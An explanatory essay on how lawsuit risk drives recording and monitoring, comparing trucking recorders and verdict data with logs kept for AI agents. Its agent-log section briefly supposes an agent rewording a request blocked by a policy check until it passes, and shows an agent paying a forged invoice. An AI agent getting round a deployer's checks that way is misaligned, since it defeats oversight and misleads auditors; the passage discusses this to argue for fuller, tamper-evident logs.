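# Litigation exposure as a driver of monitoring and record-keeping for AI agents

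## Lawsuits, truck recorders and AI agent logs: the background

Litigation exposure is what a firm can expect to lose through lawsuits in damages, settlements, legal costs and higher insurance premiums. American trucking companies most fear the nuclear verdict, a jury award of more than $10 million before any reduction or reversal on appeal. Such awards grew in the same years that fleets put recorders, cameras and location trackers into their trucks, and the trade press presents the equipment as a defence against the awards. FleetOwner's *Fleets Explained* (2026), for instance, recommends dashcams because the footage can help show who was responsible for a crash.

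Companies that use AI agents now face a similar choice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The organisation that uses one, called the deployer, can keep a detailed record of what the agent did, a thin one, or none. If the agent does harm and someone sues, that record becomes evidence that may help either side. Trucking has a longer history with this kind of evidence, and one Texas case went through nearly every stage of a lawsuit.

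### From crash to verdict, and after

On 30 December 2014, during a winter storm warning, a pickup truck lost control on an icy stretch of Interstate 20 near Odessa, Texas. It crossed a 42-foot grass median and collided with an 18-wheeler belonging to the carrier Werner Enterprises. Seven-year-old Zachery Blake died, and his twelve-year-old sister was left quadriplegic with a severe brain injury. The Werner driver, Shiraz Ali, was a trainee whose trainer was asleep in the truck. The children's mother and the girl's guardian sued both Ali and Werner, and the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals' *Werner Enterprises, Inc. and Shiraz A. Ali v. Jennifer Blake* (2023) recounts what the jury heard.

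The claim against Ali was for negligence. To win, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Courts judge breach against the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonable person or firm. Ali's duty was to drive at the speed an ordinarily prudent person would choose in those conditions, which can be far below the speed limit. Under the state's manual, commercial drivers should slow to a crawl on ice. The Blakes' expert put a crawl at 10 to 15 miles per hour, and Ali was doing about 50 when the pickup slid. Werner's own reconstruction expert agreed that there would have been no crash at 15.

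Ali was working for Werner at the time, so the company had to answer for his negligence whether or not it had done anything wrong itself. Lawyers call this respondeat superior, or vicarious liability, and Werner admitted that it applied. The Blakes also brought direct claims, which allege that the company itself was at fault. They alleged that Werner had trained and supervised Ali badly. In other cases, plaintiffs allege that the company should never have hired the driver. Direct claims matter for record-keeping because they turn the company's own files into evidence.

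The other side obtains those files through discovery, in which each party must hand over relevant records. For a carrier, these include training files, driving logs, messages and whatever the truck's devices saved. The duty to preserve them starts earlier, generally once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which after a fatal crash is almost immediately. Courts can impose sanctions for spoliation, which means destroying, altering or failing to keep evidence. In the Werner case, one stored message damaged the defense. Ali testified that he had not known he was carrying a just-in-time load, the kind on which late deliveries can bring discipline. The truck's in-cab messaging system had notified him of this three minutes after he left the yard, in a message that included the words "on time service is critical".

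The parties can settle a suit at any point, and most civil suits end that way. The Blakes settled with the pickup's driver, Trey Salinas, and according to the law firm WSHB they received a credit for that settlement before the court entered judgment against Ali and Werner. How much a company will pay to settle depends on what it fears a jury would award, so a large verdict can raise settlements in many cases that never reach a jury.

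Werner did not settle, and the trial took 25 days. The jury learned that Ali had scored 8 out of 21 on an evaluation two weeks before the crash, that he had 55 hours in the company's training programme, and that he had to drive without the outside-temperature gauge. Jurors then divided the fault three times, under three versions of the question:

| Conduct the jury could weigh | Werner's other employees | Ali | Salinas |
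|---|---|---|---|
| The two drivers only | n/a | 45% | 55% |
| Also Werner's other employees, leaving out training and supervision | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| Also training and supervision | 70% | 14% | 16% |

Werner is liable for Ali's share as well as its own, so its total rose from 45% to 62% to 84%. In a 2025 concurrence in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. and Shiraz A. Ali v. Jennifer Blake*, which one other justice of the Texas Supreme Court joined, Justice Evan Young saw the increase as a warning that evidence about training can inflame a jury. He leaned towards the "admission rule", under which claims about hiring, training and supervision are dropped once the employer accepts responsibility for the driver. He saw no good reason to allow discovery based on those claims after that point either. A fleet in a state with that rule faces less legal risk from its own training files.

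Courts can award punitive damages to punish a defendant, in addition to compensatory damages that repay the loss. According to Young, an employer in Texas owes punitive damages only if it authorised the act, recklessly employed an unfit worker, employed the wrongdoer as a manager, or approved the act afterwards. The Blakes alleged gross negligence, which could have allowed punitive damages, but the jury rejected the claim. Records can decide such claims, and a plaintiff would want to find evidence that the employer was repeatedly warned about a driver and did nothing.

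FreightWaves' *Werner triumphs at Texas Supreme Court in nine-figure nuclear verdict case* reports that the award against Werner was almost $90 million and that interest brought the judgment to more than $100 million. After insurance, the most Werner could lose was $10 million. Fleets therefore pay much of their litigation costs through insurance premiums, and insurers have their own reasons to care about cameras.

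The appeal court upheld the judgment in 2023, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed it on causation in June 2025. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Plaintiffs Must Prove Defendant's Negligence A Substantial Factor...* (2025) explains the test. Proximate cause requires foreseeability and cause in fact. Cause in fact requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. Ali's speed met the "but for" test but was not a substantial factor. The sole substantial factor was Salinas losing control, and the truck's presence in its proper lane at that moment was a "happenstance of place and time". Because Ali was not liable, the claims about Werner's training also failed.

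The reversal came ten and a half years after the crash and about seven after the trial court's judgment. FreightWaves notes that in 2018 people considered the verdict the largest ever against a trucking company. A fleet manager deciding in 2019 whether to buy cameras knew about the verdict but could not have known it would be reversed.

### What a truck records

An event recorder saves data or video from around the time of a trigger, such as hard braking or a crash. Telematics equipment sends a vehicle's location, speed and other data to the fleet during the trip. A modern truck may carry several such devices, but federal law requires only one of them.

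| Device | What it captures | Federal requirement for heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Engine control module | Typically speed, throttle and braking around a sudden stop | None as a crash recorder |
| Electronic logging device (ELD) | Driving hours, with time, place and identity | Yes, with exemptions |
| Telematics unit | Location, speed, engine faults, often messages | None beyond the ELD |
| Event-triggered camera | Some seconds of video before and after a trigger | None |
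| Continuous camera | The whole trip, usually until new video overwrites old | None |

The ELD exists to enforce limits on working time: at most 11 hours of driving, within a 14-hour window, after 10 hours off duty. The rules, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), gave carriers until 18 December 2017 to install one. They exempt vehicles made before model year 2000, drivers who need a log on no more than 8 days in 30, and some jobs in which the truck itself is being delivered. The regulation, as reprinted by J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2024), lists eight items that the device records automatically: date, time, location, engine hours, miles, and the identities of driver, vehicle and carrier. The list does not include speed or braking. According to Arnold & Itkin, a law firm that represents injured people, the device records location once an hour while the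 truck is moving, accurate to about a mile. ELD records can therefore show that a driver had been at the wheel too long, but they are almost no use for determining whether he braked in time.

The eCFR rules also forbid drivers and carriers from falsifying these records or tampering with the device, and they require the carrier to keep the records for at least six months. Texas generally gives an injured person two years to sue, so a carrier can lawfully delete old logs well before a claim arrives, unless something has already triggered the duty to preserve them.

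A truck's engine control unit keeps data to run the engine, but investigators also read that data after a crash. School Transportation News reports that the National Transportation Safety Board has used the memory in these units this way. A federal rule on event data recorders applies only to vehicles that have a recorder and weigh up to 8,500 pounds, according to the text reproduced on the regulation site CustomsMobile, while a loaded 18-wheeler can weigh 80,000 pounds.

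Cameras differ in when they save footage and in where they point. In a crash like the one near Odessa, a road-facing camera would show the pickup coming across the median. A driver-facing camera would show whether the trainee was watching the road, and might show that nobody was sitting beside him. Road-facing footage mostly helps a careful fleet, while driver-facing footage is riskier.

Because the ELD is compulsory, its spread is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits. Cameras and wider telematics are voluntary, so their adoption is better evidence. But many vendors sell the ELD and telematics as one product, so some fleets may have adopted telematics because they had to buy an ELD.

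### What an agent's log holds

An agent log is the stored record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and sometimes its written reasoning. If a bookkeeping firm used an agent to pay its clients' bills, a good log of one payment might look like the fictional one below. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar fields for a system that intercepts every tool call and stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision.

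| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction | Clerk: pay this month's invoice from Hallam Paper |
| 09:14:02 | Model version | Name and version of the model, version of its standing instructions |
| 09:14:05 | Retrieved documents | Invoice 4471: $8,240, pay to account ending 9052. Supplier record: Hallam Paper, account ending 3306 |
| 09:14:11 | Tool call | make_payment: payee Hallam Paper, account ending 9052, amount $8,240, reference 4471 |
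| 09:14:11 | Policy decision | Held: payments above $5,000 need a manager's approval |
| 09:31:40 | Approval | Manager approves. Screen showed payee and amount |
| 09:31:42 | Result | Bank accepts payment, confirmation number returned |

The account numbers do not match. Someone forged an invoice, the agent followed it, and the manager approved the payment without seeing where it was going.

This is excellent logging, because the log contains everything needed to spot the fraud. Monitoring also requires someone or something to watch conduct while it happens, or soon after, so that someone can intervene. A person or a program that compared the two account numbers before 09:31 could have stopped the payment. Nobody did, and perhaps nobody will read the log until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later.

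Werner's lawyers argued that the truck's safety equipment had supervised Ali: a sensor could alert the company if he followed another vehicle too closely, a governor capped his speed at 65 mph, and a stability system could detect a loss of traction. The Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals answered that none of this equipment could have helped him recognise black ice, and that his trainer could not supervise him while asleep. The later reversal was based on causation and did not address that reasoning.

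Auditability is the property of a system that lets an outsider reconstruct and check what it did. Nian and colleagues distinguish it from auditing, which is the work of checking, and from accountability, which is the goal of being able to say whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. An auditor can check only what the log's fields record. If the log had recorded the call to make_payment without the arguments, an auditor would know that the agent paid someone but not whom. If it had omitted approvals, nobody could tell from the log whether the firm had followed its own $5,000 rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, and prove that this happens whenever a required field is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log contains. The log also needs to include failed attempts. If a policy check had blocked the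 agent's first try and the agent had reworded the request until it went through, a log of the successful payment alone would show nothing wrong.

Then there is the question of who can change the log. Suppose the client sues the bookkeeping firm for negligence. The entry for retrieved documents is damaging, because it proves that the firm had the right account number on file. If the log sits in an ordinary database, an employee could delete the supplier record from that entry and leave no trace, which is why a log that its owner can edit unnoticed is weak ground for an audit. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels:

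- none;
- append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- hash-chained, where each entry is tied to the one before by a digital fingerprint, so that a change to one breaks the links after it;
- signed, where a digital signature lets a third party verify the entries without relying on the original system.

Even at the top level, a deployer that holds both the log and the signing key could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. Protection against tampering therefore depends largely on whether someone outside the deployer holds the key or an earlier copy of the log.

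The threat of a lawsuit could push a firm in several directions. The firm may want a log that could clear it, and keeping one need not slow the agent much. In the system that Nian and colleagues describe, intercepting each call and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But a bookkeeping firm that foresaw the client's suit might prefer not to store retrieved documents, or to delete them after thirty days. It might also store everything and pay nobody to review it. Trucking fleets have had the same options for years. The question for both fleets and deployers of AI agents is whether the threat of lawsuits produces records, useful monitoring, both or neither.

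## What verdict databases show about trucking's exposure

No public agency keeps a full register of American jury awards, so anyone studying what trucking companies lose in court has to compile cases from court papers, news reports and commercial verdict services. The best-known collection belongs to the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body. Trucking executives make up most of its board, which in 2020 included the chief executive of Werner.

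### The 2020 count

Murray, Williams and Speltz gathered 600 cases for their ATRI study, *Understanding the Impact of Nuclear Verdicts on the Trucking Industry* (2020). The cases came from several outside sources, including a litigation database firm. The researchers dropped 149 for missing information and "lack of statistical merit", which left 451. The plaintiff won $1 million or more in 344 of those. The defence won the other 107, and the researchers recorded the award in those as $0. The dataset includes no cases in which the plaintiff won less than $1 million.

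The number of awards over $1 million rose from 79 in 2005–2011 to 265 in 2012–2019, an increase of 235%. The yearly mean rose from $2.3 million in 2010 to $22.3 million in 2018, but nearly all of that growth came between 2017 and 2018, when it rose 483% from about $3.8 million. Across all 451 cases, however, the mean was only $3.16 million and the median was $1.75 million.

A few awards can move a mean this far. If ten awards were $1.75 million each, the mean and the median would both be $1.75 million. Replacing one of them with $91 million, the largest award in ATRI's sample, would raise the mean to $10.7 million and leave the median unchanged.

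ATRI's real sample is nearly as lopsided. Cases in which children died or were injured averaged $42.3 million, and the rest averaged $2.3 million. For those averages to match the overall mean, nine or ten of the 451 cases must have involved children, and those few cases would account for more than a quarter of all the money.

Murray and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for deaths, brain and spinal injuries, children and expert witnesses. They found that awards grew by about $118,000 a year, without adjusting for inflation. That adds up to less than $1 million from 2010 to 2018, a period in which the yearly mean award rose by $20 million. The regression is the better guide to how awards changed in ordinary serious cases.

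### What the critics found

D. J. Young III, a lawyer who represents people injured by trucks, replied on the day ATRI published its report. In *ATRI's 2020 Nuclear Verdict Report is Misleading*, Young (2020) wrote that fewer than 40 of the 451 awards exceeded $10 million. Murray and colleagues don't report how many awards exceeded that amount. By their figures, about 75 exceeded $5 million, so most of the awards in the study, which has "nuclear verdicts" in its title, were between $1 million and $5 million.

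Nobody outside ATRI can say what caused the jump in 2018, because Murray and colleagues did not publish their list of cases. LegalReader's *What Did the ATRI Report Actually Tell Us About Nuclear Verdicts* (2021) suggests that the $91 million award could have caused it alone. That is possible only if the sample held about five cases for the year, assuming the others averaged the same as in 2017. Young attributed the jump to two Texas awards of $101 million and $260 million, but both exceed ATRI's maximum, so they cannot have been in the sample. This is a problem for ATRI too, because its researchers missed or excluded two of the year's largest awards. Their introduction also describes two verdicts of about $280 million, neither of which can be among the 451 cases.

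In *Debunking the Myths of ATRI's "Nuclear Verdict" Report* (2021), the Truck Safety Coalition, which campaigns for the victims of truck crashes, compares ATRI's counts for the early years with those of a newsletter called *Tractor-Trailer Torts*.

| Year | Awards over $1 million, ATRI | Awards over $1 million, newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 or 3 | at least 26, from the second half of the year |
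| 2008 | 0 | at least 38 |
| 2009 | 7 or 8 | at least 26 |
| 2010 | 6 or 7 | at least 29 |

The coalition estimates that ATRI missed at least 100 early awards. Adding them to the 79 that ATRI counted would reduce the increase between the two periods from 235% to 48%. That correction is probably too large, because the coalition did not run the same check on 2012–2019, where awards may also be missing, and the newsletter's publisher does not present its list as complete or representative. Still, the 235% figure depends on a count of zero for 2008, which is hard to defend.

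Other objections are smaller, but most give reasons to expect more large awards in the later period even if juries and lawyers had not changed. That period is a year longer. The $1 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so the sample excluded an award of $764,000 in 2005, although that was worth as much as $1 million in 2019. There were also more crashes. According to LegalReader, 5,005 people died in crashes involving large trucks in 2019, 48% more than in 2009. Murray and colleagues also loosely call the Werner jury's award one of the industry's largest "settlements", and the coalition suspects that some real settlements got into the data.

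But awards probably did grow in the 2010s, and the better evidence for this comes from outside trucking. Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Eyes Impact of Legal System Abuse and Social Inflation* (2024) reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that trial awards for personal injury and wrongful death rose by 7.6% a year from 2010 to 2019, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate awards nearly double in nine years, whereas the yearly mean in ATRI's data rose almost tenfold in eight.

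### What the company knew

ATRI returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Trucking Litigation: A Forensic Analysis*, which draws on six years of cases and includes settlements. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Study Examines the Scale and Causes of Growing Trucking Litigation Awards* (2025), filings in a sample of 20 states rose by 3.7% a year from 2014, while injury and fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 3.6% a year nationwide. If both rates held for nine years, lawsuits per crash rose by only about 1% over that period. ATRI's own figures therefore give almost no support to trucking companies' frequent complaint that people have become quicker to sue them.

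ATRI found that the larger half of awards grew in size by 5.7% a year, a rate that doubles an award in twelve to thirteen years. Trucking Dive reports that among awards of $1 million or more, the median rose by about $59,000 a year from 2011 through 2023. The upper quartile, the level that only a quarter of awards exceed, rose by about $265,000 a year. The typical large award has become somewhat more expensive, while the bad outcomes that companies worry about when they buy insurance have become much worse.

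Cannon (2025), in *Frequency of lawsuits, size of jury verdicts against motor carriers rising*, gives $36 million as the median nuclear verdict in 2022, but this is not a trucking figure. It comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, whose *New US Chamber Research Shows Nuclear Verdicts Continue to Increase* reports it for product liability cases.

The 2025 study's estimate of how awards vary with the plaintiff's allegations is its most important finding for record-keeping. FreightWaves' *ATRI: Pre-crash negligence triples trucking company liability* gives the percentages, and the last column applies them to a case otherwise worth $1 million.

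| Allegation | Expected change in award | A $1 million award becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | +340.7% | $4.4 million |
| Improper hiring or onboarding | +272.3% | $3.7 million |
| Gross negligence | +193.4% | $2.9 million |
| Speeding | +56.1% | $1.6 million |

Improper hiring or onboarding includes taking on a driver with a long history of unsafe driving, failing to check previous jobs, skipping a road test and failing to train. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that in many of these cases the employer knew something was wrong and went ahead anyway. ATRI counted a case as gross negligence when the plaintiff explicitly accused the defendant of knowingly and recklessly disregarding other people's safety.

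A plaintiff can prove speeding from skid marks or engine data, but needs the company's files to prove what the company knew. Suppose a fleet's telematics system flags the same driver for speeding six times in the spring, nobody speaks to him, and he hits a car in June. Because of the alerts, the case is about a company that knew and did nothing as well as a driver who went too fast. ATRI's figures suggest that such a case costs far more than one about the driver's speeding alone. A company with an empty file can still be liable for what it should have known, because failing to check or train a driver is also on the list.

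Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Abuse Strains Trucking Industry* quotes the ATRI study's warning that safety technology and driver coaching create evidence for plaintiffs, even where they make driving safer. ATRI argues that such data would not exist "if the company did not care as much about safety". That is a plausible account of the incentive, but ATRI's award percentages do not test it. A test would need to compare similar crashes at fleets with and without such data, and count the cases that the data helped the fleet win or avoid.

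The percentages are correlations and probably overstate the effect of the files. Lawyers will search a company's records much harder when the client is paralysed than when he has a sore shoulder, so allegations about hiring should cluster in cases that were going to be expensive anyway. Controlling for other forms of negligence, as FreightWaves says the estimates do, would not remove this problem. Cannon reports from the same study that a death raised the expected award by more than 380%, more than any allegation in the table, so FreightWaves goes too far in writing that crash severity is no longer the main driver of awards.

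In the 2020 sample, plaintiffs won all 26 cases that raised violations of the working-time or logbook rules and all 14 that raised the driver's history, compared with about three-quarters of the cases in the main sample. They also won 11 of the 12 cases about phone use, losing the one in which the plaintiff could not prove that the driver had used the phone at the time of the crash.

### How verdicts reach fleets that nobody has sued

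Most fleets will never face a nuclear verdict. The fleets and insurers that answered ATRI's survey in 2020 generally agreed that such verdicts are uncommon and do not directly put carriers out of business, though many blamed the insurance costs that follow. An insurer that pays large claims has to recover the money from its other customers, and small fleets pay the most per mile. Murray and colleagues gave these averages:

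| Trucks in fleet | Premium per mile | Premium per truck at 100,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 16.5 cents | $16,500 |
| 5–25 | 16.2 cents | $16,200 |
| 26–100 | 9.2 cents | $9,200 |
| 101–250 | 6.9 cents | $6,900 |
| 251–1,000 | 6.9 cents | $6,900 |
| More than 1,000 | 4.9 cents | $4,900 |

By 2024, fleets of 5 to 25 trucks were paying 20.3 cents a mile for liability cover and fleets of 26 to 100 were paying 16.1 cents, according to figures in Truck Driver News' *Truck Insurance Up Despite Fewer Crashes, More Safety Tech*. The largest fleets pay lower premiums partly because many of them cover the first part of each claim themselves, as Werner did with the first $10 million, so their premiums understate what a lawsuit can cost them.

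Safety records also affect the price. One respondent to the 2020 survey reported annual increases of 8 to 10% for low-risk carriers and 35 to 40% for new, average and marginal ones, three years in a row. If that was typical, a fleet had good reason to collect proof that its drivers were careful.

The industry's average liability premium per mile does not closely follow the verdict headlines. LegalReader points out that ATRI's figure was 6.7 cents in 2011 and 6.8 cents in 2019, although ATRI found a sharp rise in large awards over those years. Some delay is to be expected, because claims take years to close, and premiums did rise afterwards, to 8.7 cents in 2020 and 9.9 cents in 2023 (Murray, 2025). ATRI's May 2026 insurance study, summarised in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?*, found that liability premiums rose by nearly 38% between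 2015 and 2024, to a record 10.2 cents, while crash rates fell. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the increase after inflation is small. Liability premiums are also a small part of a carrier's costs, at between 4% and 5% of the $2.336 a mile that it cost to run a truck in 2025, a total that was up 3.4% from the year before (ATRI, 2026).

Large awards show up more clearly in the price of high cover. Companies buy liability insurance in layers, and the layer from $10 million to $15 million pays out only when a claim passes $10 million. FleetOwner's *ATRI releases insurance cost research to help fleets manage risk* reports that the price of this layer rose by 45% from 2021 to 2024, to 1.05 cents a mile. The price of the layer from $5 million to $10 million rose by 34%, to 1.58 cents, and the price of primary cover rose more slowly than either. ATRI attributes the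 increases to litigation, which is probably part of the cause, but general inflation was also high in those years, and it pushes more claims past a fixed dollar threshold. CAS/Triple-I's *Increasing Inflation on Liability Insurance* (2025) acknowledges that its method cannot separate general inflation from "social inflation", the insurers' term for growth in claims that occurs because people have become more willing to sue and juries more willing to award large sums.

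### What defendants finally pay

The amount awarded at trial can differ from the amount paid. The RAND study that found trial awards rising by 7.6% a year also found that the average size of bodily injury claims under certain commercial and personal policies rose by only 2.7% a year after inflation. Over nine years, those rates amount to increases of 93% for awards and 27% for claims.

Plaintiffs can collect far less than a jury awards. A Florida jury awarded $411 million against the carrier Top Auto Express, but the Truck Safety Coalition reports that the plaintiff received $1 million because the company was defunct and its insurance policy paid no more than that. Young traced about 40 trucking verdicts of more than $10 million since 2011 and concluded, largely from court dockets that stop abruptly, that the parties had privately resolved almost all of them. He also guessed that they settled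 for much less than the verdict and within the insurance limits, which is reasonable, but he seldom had the settlement amounts.

Werner is the best-documented example. Chief Justice Blacklock's 2025 opinion for the Texas Supreme Court in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake* lists three awards: $16.5 million to Jennifer Blake, $5 million to her son Nathan and $68.2 million to her daughter Brianna. The awards total $89,687,994 before costs and interest. The court assumed that the driver, Ali, had been negligent, but in ruling on causation it stressed that he had only about two seconds to react, and the Blakes' own expert did not criticize his reaction. The court left open whether Texas should adopt the admission rule.

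The $91 million award in ATRI's 2020 sample is probably this one, judging by its size and the 2018 date LegalReader gives it. If so, the sample includes the full award because ATRI recorded jury verdicts. Replacing that award with the final result would lower the sample's mean by about $200,000, to $2.96 million, and leave the median about the same.

But a nuclear verdict can hurt a company even if it is never paid, because the liability can grow on the company's books for years during an appeal. After the ruling, Werner Enterprises (2025) reversed a net liability of $45.7 million, which covered its uninsured share and accrued interest. If the uninsured share was $10 million, interest made up most of the rest.

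### Cases and questions outside the data

ATRI estimated that 487 of the 12,817 tractor-trailer injury suits in state courts in 2022, or less than 4%, ended in a trial, according to Transport Topics. Many of the others ended in settlements, whose terms are mostly secret, so no database can show what the typical lawsuit costs. The settlements that ATRI obtained for its 2025 study were lower than verdicts in cases worth $5 million or more, but higher in cases worth less than $1 million. Companies may be overpaying on small claims to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. If so, a video that quickly shows who was at fault could save them money in thousands of unpublicized disputes.

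None of this evidence measures how lawsuits affect recording. The 2020 regression has variables for deaths, injuries, children and expert witnesses, but none for whether the truck carried a camera or whether the company kept the footage. Murray and colleagues connect the spread of cameras with fear of large verdicts, but they base this on survey answers. The 2025 study comes closer by counting tampering with evidence as a type of negligence, but it misses companies that chose not to make a record at all. To find out whether exposure led fleets to record more, a researcher would need to know which fleets bought recorders and when, then compare places or years in which the legal threat differed.

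## What fleets, insurers, lawyers and drivers say in surveys about recorders

Most of the evidence on when and why fleets bought cameras comes from surveys. These surveys have small samples, and equipment vendors paid for several of them. They are still worth reading closely because the lawyers and insurers who responded also described how they want fleets to record.

### How many fleets have cameras

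In 2019, the news site FreightWaves surveyed 211 fleets for J. J. Keller, a compliance company that sells camera services, and reported the survey in *Leveraging the Benefits of Dash Cam Technology*. At about the same time, the market research firm C.J. Driscoll surveyed 200 American trucking fleets by telephone. The site's *Survey finds high number of fleets running in-cab cameras* lists mobile networks and telematics suppliers among the 17 sponsors of the Driscoll survey.

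Three later surveys came from the trade press and a vendor. The magazine *Work Truck* gathered 56 responses in February 2022, and *Heavy Duty Trucking* republished the results. Lockridge (2025), *Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey*, reports the latest results of a safety survey that the two magazines run jointly. Teletrac Navman, which sells telematics and cameras, published the *Mobilizing the Future of Fleets Report* (2026), which covers four countries.

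| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. J. Keller, 2019 | 211 fleets | Dashcams on some trucks | 70% |
| C.J. Driscoll, 2019–20 | 200 US trucking fleets | Cameras on some trucks | 44% |
| Work Truck, 2022 | 56 managers of fleets that include light or medium vehicles | Video telematics | 36% |
| Heavy Duty Trucking and Work Truck, 2025 | 129 fleets, mostly with heavy trucks | In-cab cameras | 63% |
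| Teletrac Navman, October 2025 | 600 respondents in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand | Both telematics and dashcams | 74% |

The percentages do not show a believable trend, because they would mean that the share of fleets with cameras halved in three years and then doubled. J. J. Keller and Driscoll asked nearly the same question within months of each other, and their results differ by 26 points, far too much for chance. Fleets with cameras may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about cameras. Many of Work Truck's respondents worked in construction or government, and 36% of 56 is only 20 fleets. All of Teletrac Navman's respondents already used at least one safety technology, so its sample probably left out the fleets least interested in buying any.

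Only the joint magazine survey has repeated its questions. The share of respondents with in-cab cameras rose from about half in the two previous rounds to 63% in 2025, and the share with cameras that film both the road and the driver rose from 25% or less to 35%. Some of this increase probably comes from a change in who answered. Fleets with 500 or more trucks made up 8% of the sample in Lockridge (2024), *What Safety Strategies and Technologies are Trucking Fleets Using in 2024?*, but those with more than 500 made up 19% a year later. The use of every listed safety strategy, including vehicle maintenance, also rose in 2025, as one would expect if larger and better-organised fleets had joined the sample.

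In the J. J. Keller survey, FreightWaves also asked fleets when they had installed their cameras. Of those with cameras, 17% installed them in 2016, 23% in 2017 and 40% in the roughly twenty months from the start of 2018, or 1.4%, 1.9% and 2.0% a month. The average award in ATRI's data jumped between 2017 and 2018, but the monthly rate of installation barely rose. Fleets may already have been buying cameras for years because they feared lawsuits, and a large fleet can take more than a year to choose a system. Fewer than 150 fleets had cameras to report on, but their installation dates show no rush after the biggest verdicts.

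Camera counts are also a poor measure of monitoring. Clem Driscoll told FreightWaves that some fleets only store footage from basic dashcams, while others review it periodically or after an event. Larger fleets tended to do more with the data.

### Why fleets say they bought them

Teletrac Navman reports that 84% of fleet operators cite clearing their drivers of blame as a key reason for using safety technology. The same document lists the leading motives as managing insurance costs (74%), driver safety (73%) and driver well-being (67%). Clearing drivers would have topped that list at 84% but does not appear on it, so the figure probably comes from a separate question. Shchedrina, in *Fleets adopt telematics as a legal, financial defense tool*, describes insurance as the top motive for more than 75% of respondents, but 74% chose it as one motive among several.

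Fleets also have reasons to clear a driver beyond the fear of a nuclear verdict. New Zealand bars most lawsuits over accidental injury, and in Britain judges rather than juries decide nearly all such claims, yet fleets in both countries are part of the 84%. Video can protect a driver from the police or from his own employer. FreightWaves retells an executive's story about a driver of 40 years who had resisted a camera and was caught up in a crash three weeks after accepting one. Without the footage, the company would have fired him under its zero-tolerance policy. When victims sued the company and others for $40 million, the footage also gave it a strong case for getting the lawsuit dismissed.

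Fleets also had reasons to buy cameras that were unrelated to lawsuits, and some of these explain the timing at least as well. The ELD deadline of December 2017 fell in the middle of the period when most of the J. J. Keller respondents installed cameras. Heavy Duty Trucking's *How Telematics Can Improve a Truck Fleet's Operations* (2019) credits ELDs with opening "a whole new frontier" in telematics. Adding cameras was easier once a fleet had a data connection in every cab and a contract with a vendor. A J. J. Keller manager told FreightWaves that camera adoption was following a path similar to that of ELDs, with smaller fleets joining as costs fell. One of the company's vice presidents said that purchase prices had dropped substantially over three or four years and that cameras often paid for themselves within a year. Both men worked for a seller, but falling prices would increase sales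 regardless of jury verdicts.

Some managers wanted cameras to enforce their own rules. Tom Kretsinger Jr., president of the carrier American Central Transport, told a trade meeting that his company had no real way to enforce a safety policy without cameras (FleetOwner, 2016). He wanted to know which drivers were texting or not wearing a seat belt. Fleets also use telematics for purposes unrelated to crashes. Guthrie, in *New ATRI research identifies key telematics performance measures for carriers*, reports that fleets rated cost per mile as the most important operating measure and that 73% used it.

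The federal government gave fleets another reason to buy cameras. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, counts crashes in a carrier's safety score. Since May 2020 it has run a permanent programme that lets carriers ask it to treat certain crashes as not preventable. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* (2026), the agency began accepting video in 2024 for a catch-all category of such crashes. In the magazines' survey, the share of fleets that had used the programme rose from 20% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, so the change may have helped camera sales in 2025, though it came too late to explain earlier sales.

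These reasons are hard to separate from litigation exposure. An insurance executive told Murray and colleagues that carriers would struggle to get cover unless they managed their safety scores, controlled claims and bought the latest safety technology. A fleet that uses video to improve its federal score may therefore be doing so to get insurance, and lawsuits account for part of the price of insurance.

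### How often video helps the fleet

ATRI's *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras*, published in April 2023, is the fullest study of what people in the industry think of in-cab video. ATRI surveyed about 2,100 truck drivers, along with legal experts and insurers. Heavy Duty Trucking describes the legal experts as defence lawyers at outside firms, companies' own lawyers, and specialists in litigation, claims or risk, most of them with more than 20 years' experience. None of these groups represents injured people. The experts and the insurers estimated how often footage clears the truck driver and how often it proves him negligent:

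| Who estimated | Camera | Clears the driver | Proves negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | Road-facing | 63% of cases | 36% of cases |
| Legal experts | Driver-facing | 49% of cases | 39% of cases |
| Insurers | Driver-facing | 52% of claims | 38% of claims |

The lawyers estimated that both kinds of camera help the fleet more often than they hurt it, by 27 points for road-facing video but only 10 for driver-facing video. A fleet that cared only about lawsuits would buy the road-facing camera first and might not buy the driver-facing one.

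These estimates are experienced people's impressions, and nobody counted the cases. The lawyers' estimates may also understate how often footage helps, because a dispute may never reach a lawyer if video clears the driver on the day of the crash and the other side gives up. The insurers, who handle claims that never become lawsuits, did give a slightly higher figure.

The percentages also don't show what a driver-facing camera adds when the truck already has a road-facing one. *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* (Transport Topics, 2023) quotes an example one driver gave ATRI, in which another motorist runs a red light and hits the truck. The road-facing camera proves that the truck had a green light, so the driver-facing camera, which shows the trucker taking a drink at the moment of impact, can only do harm.

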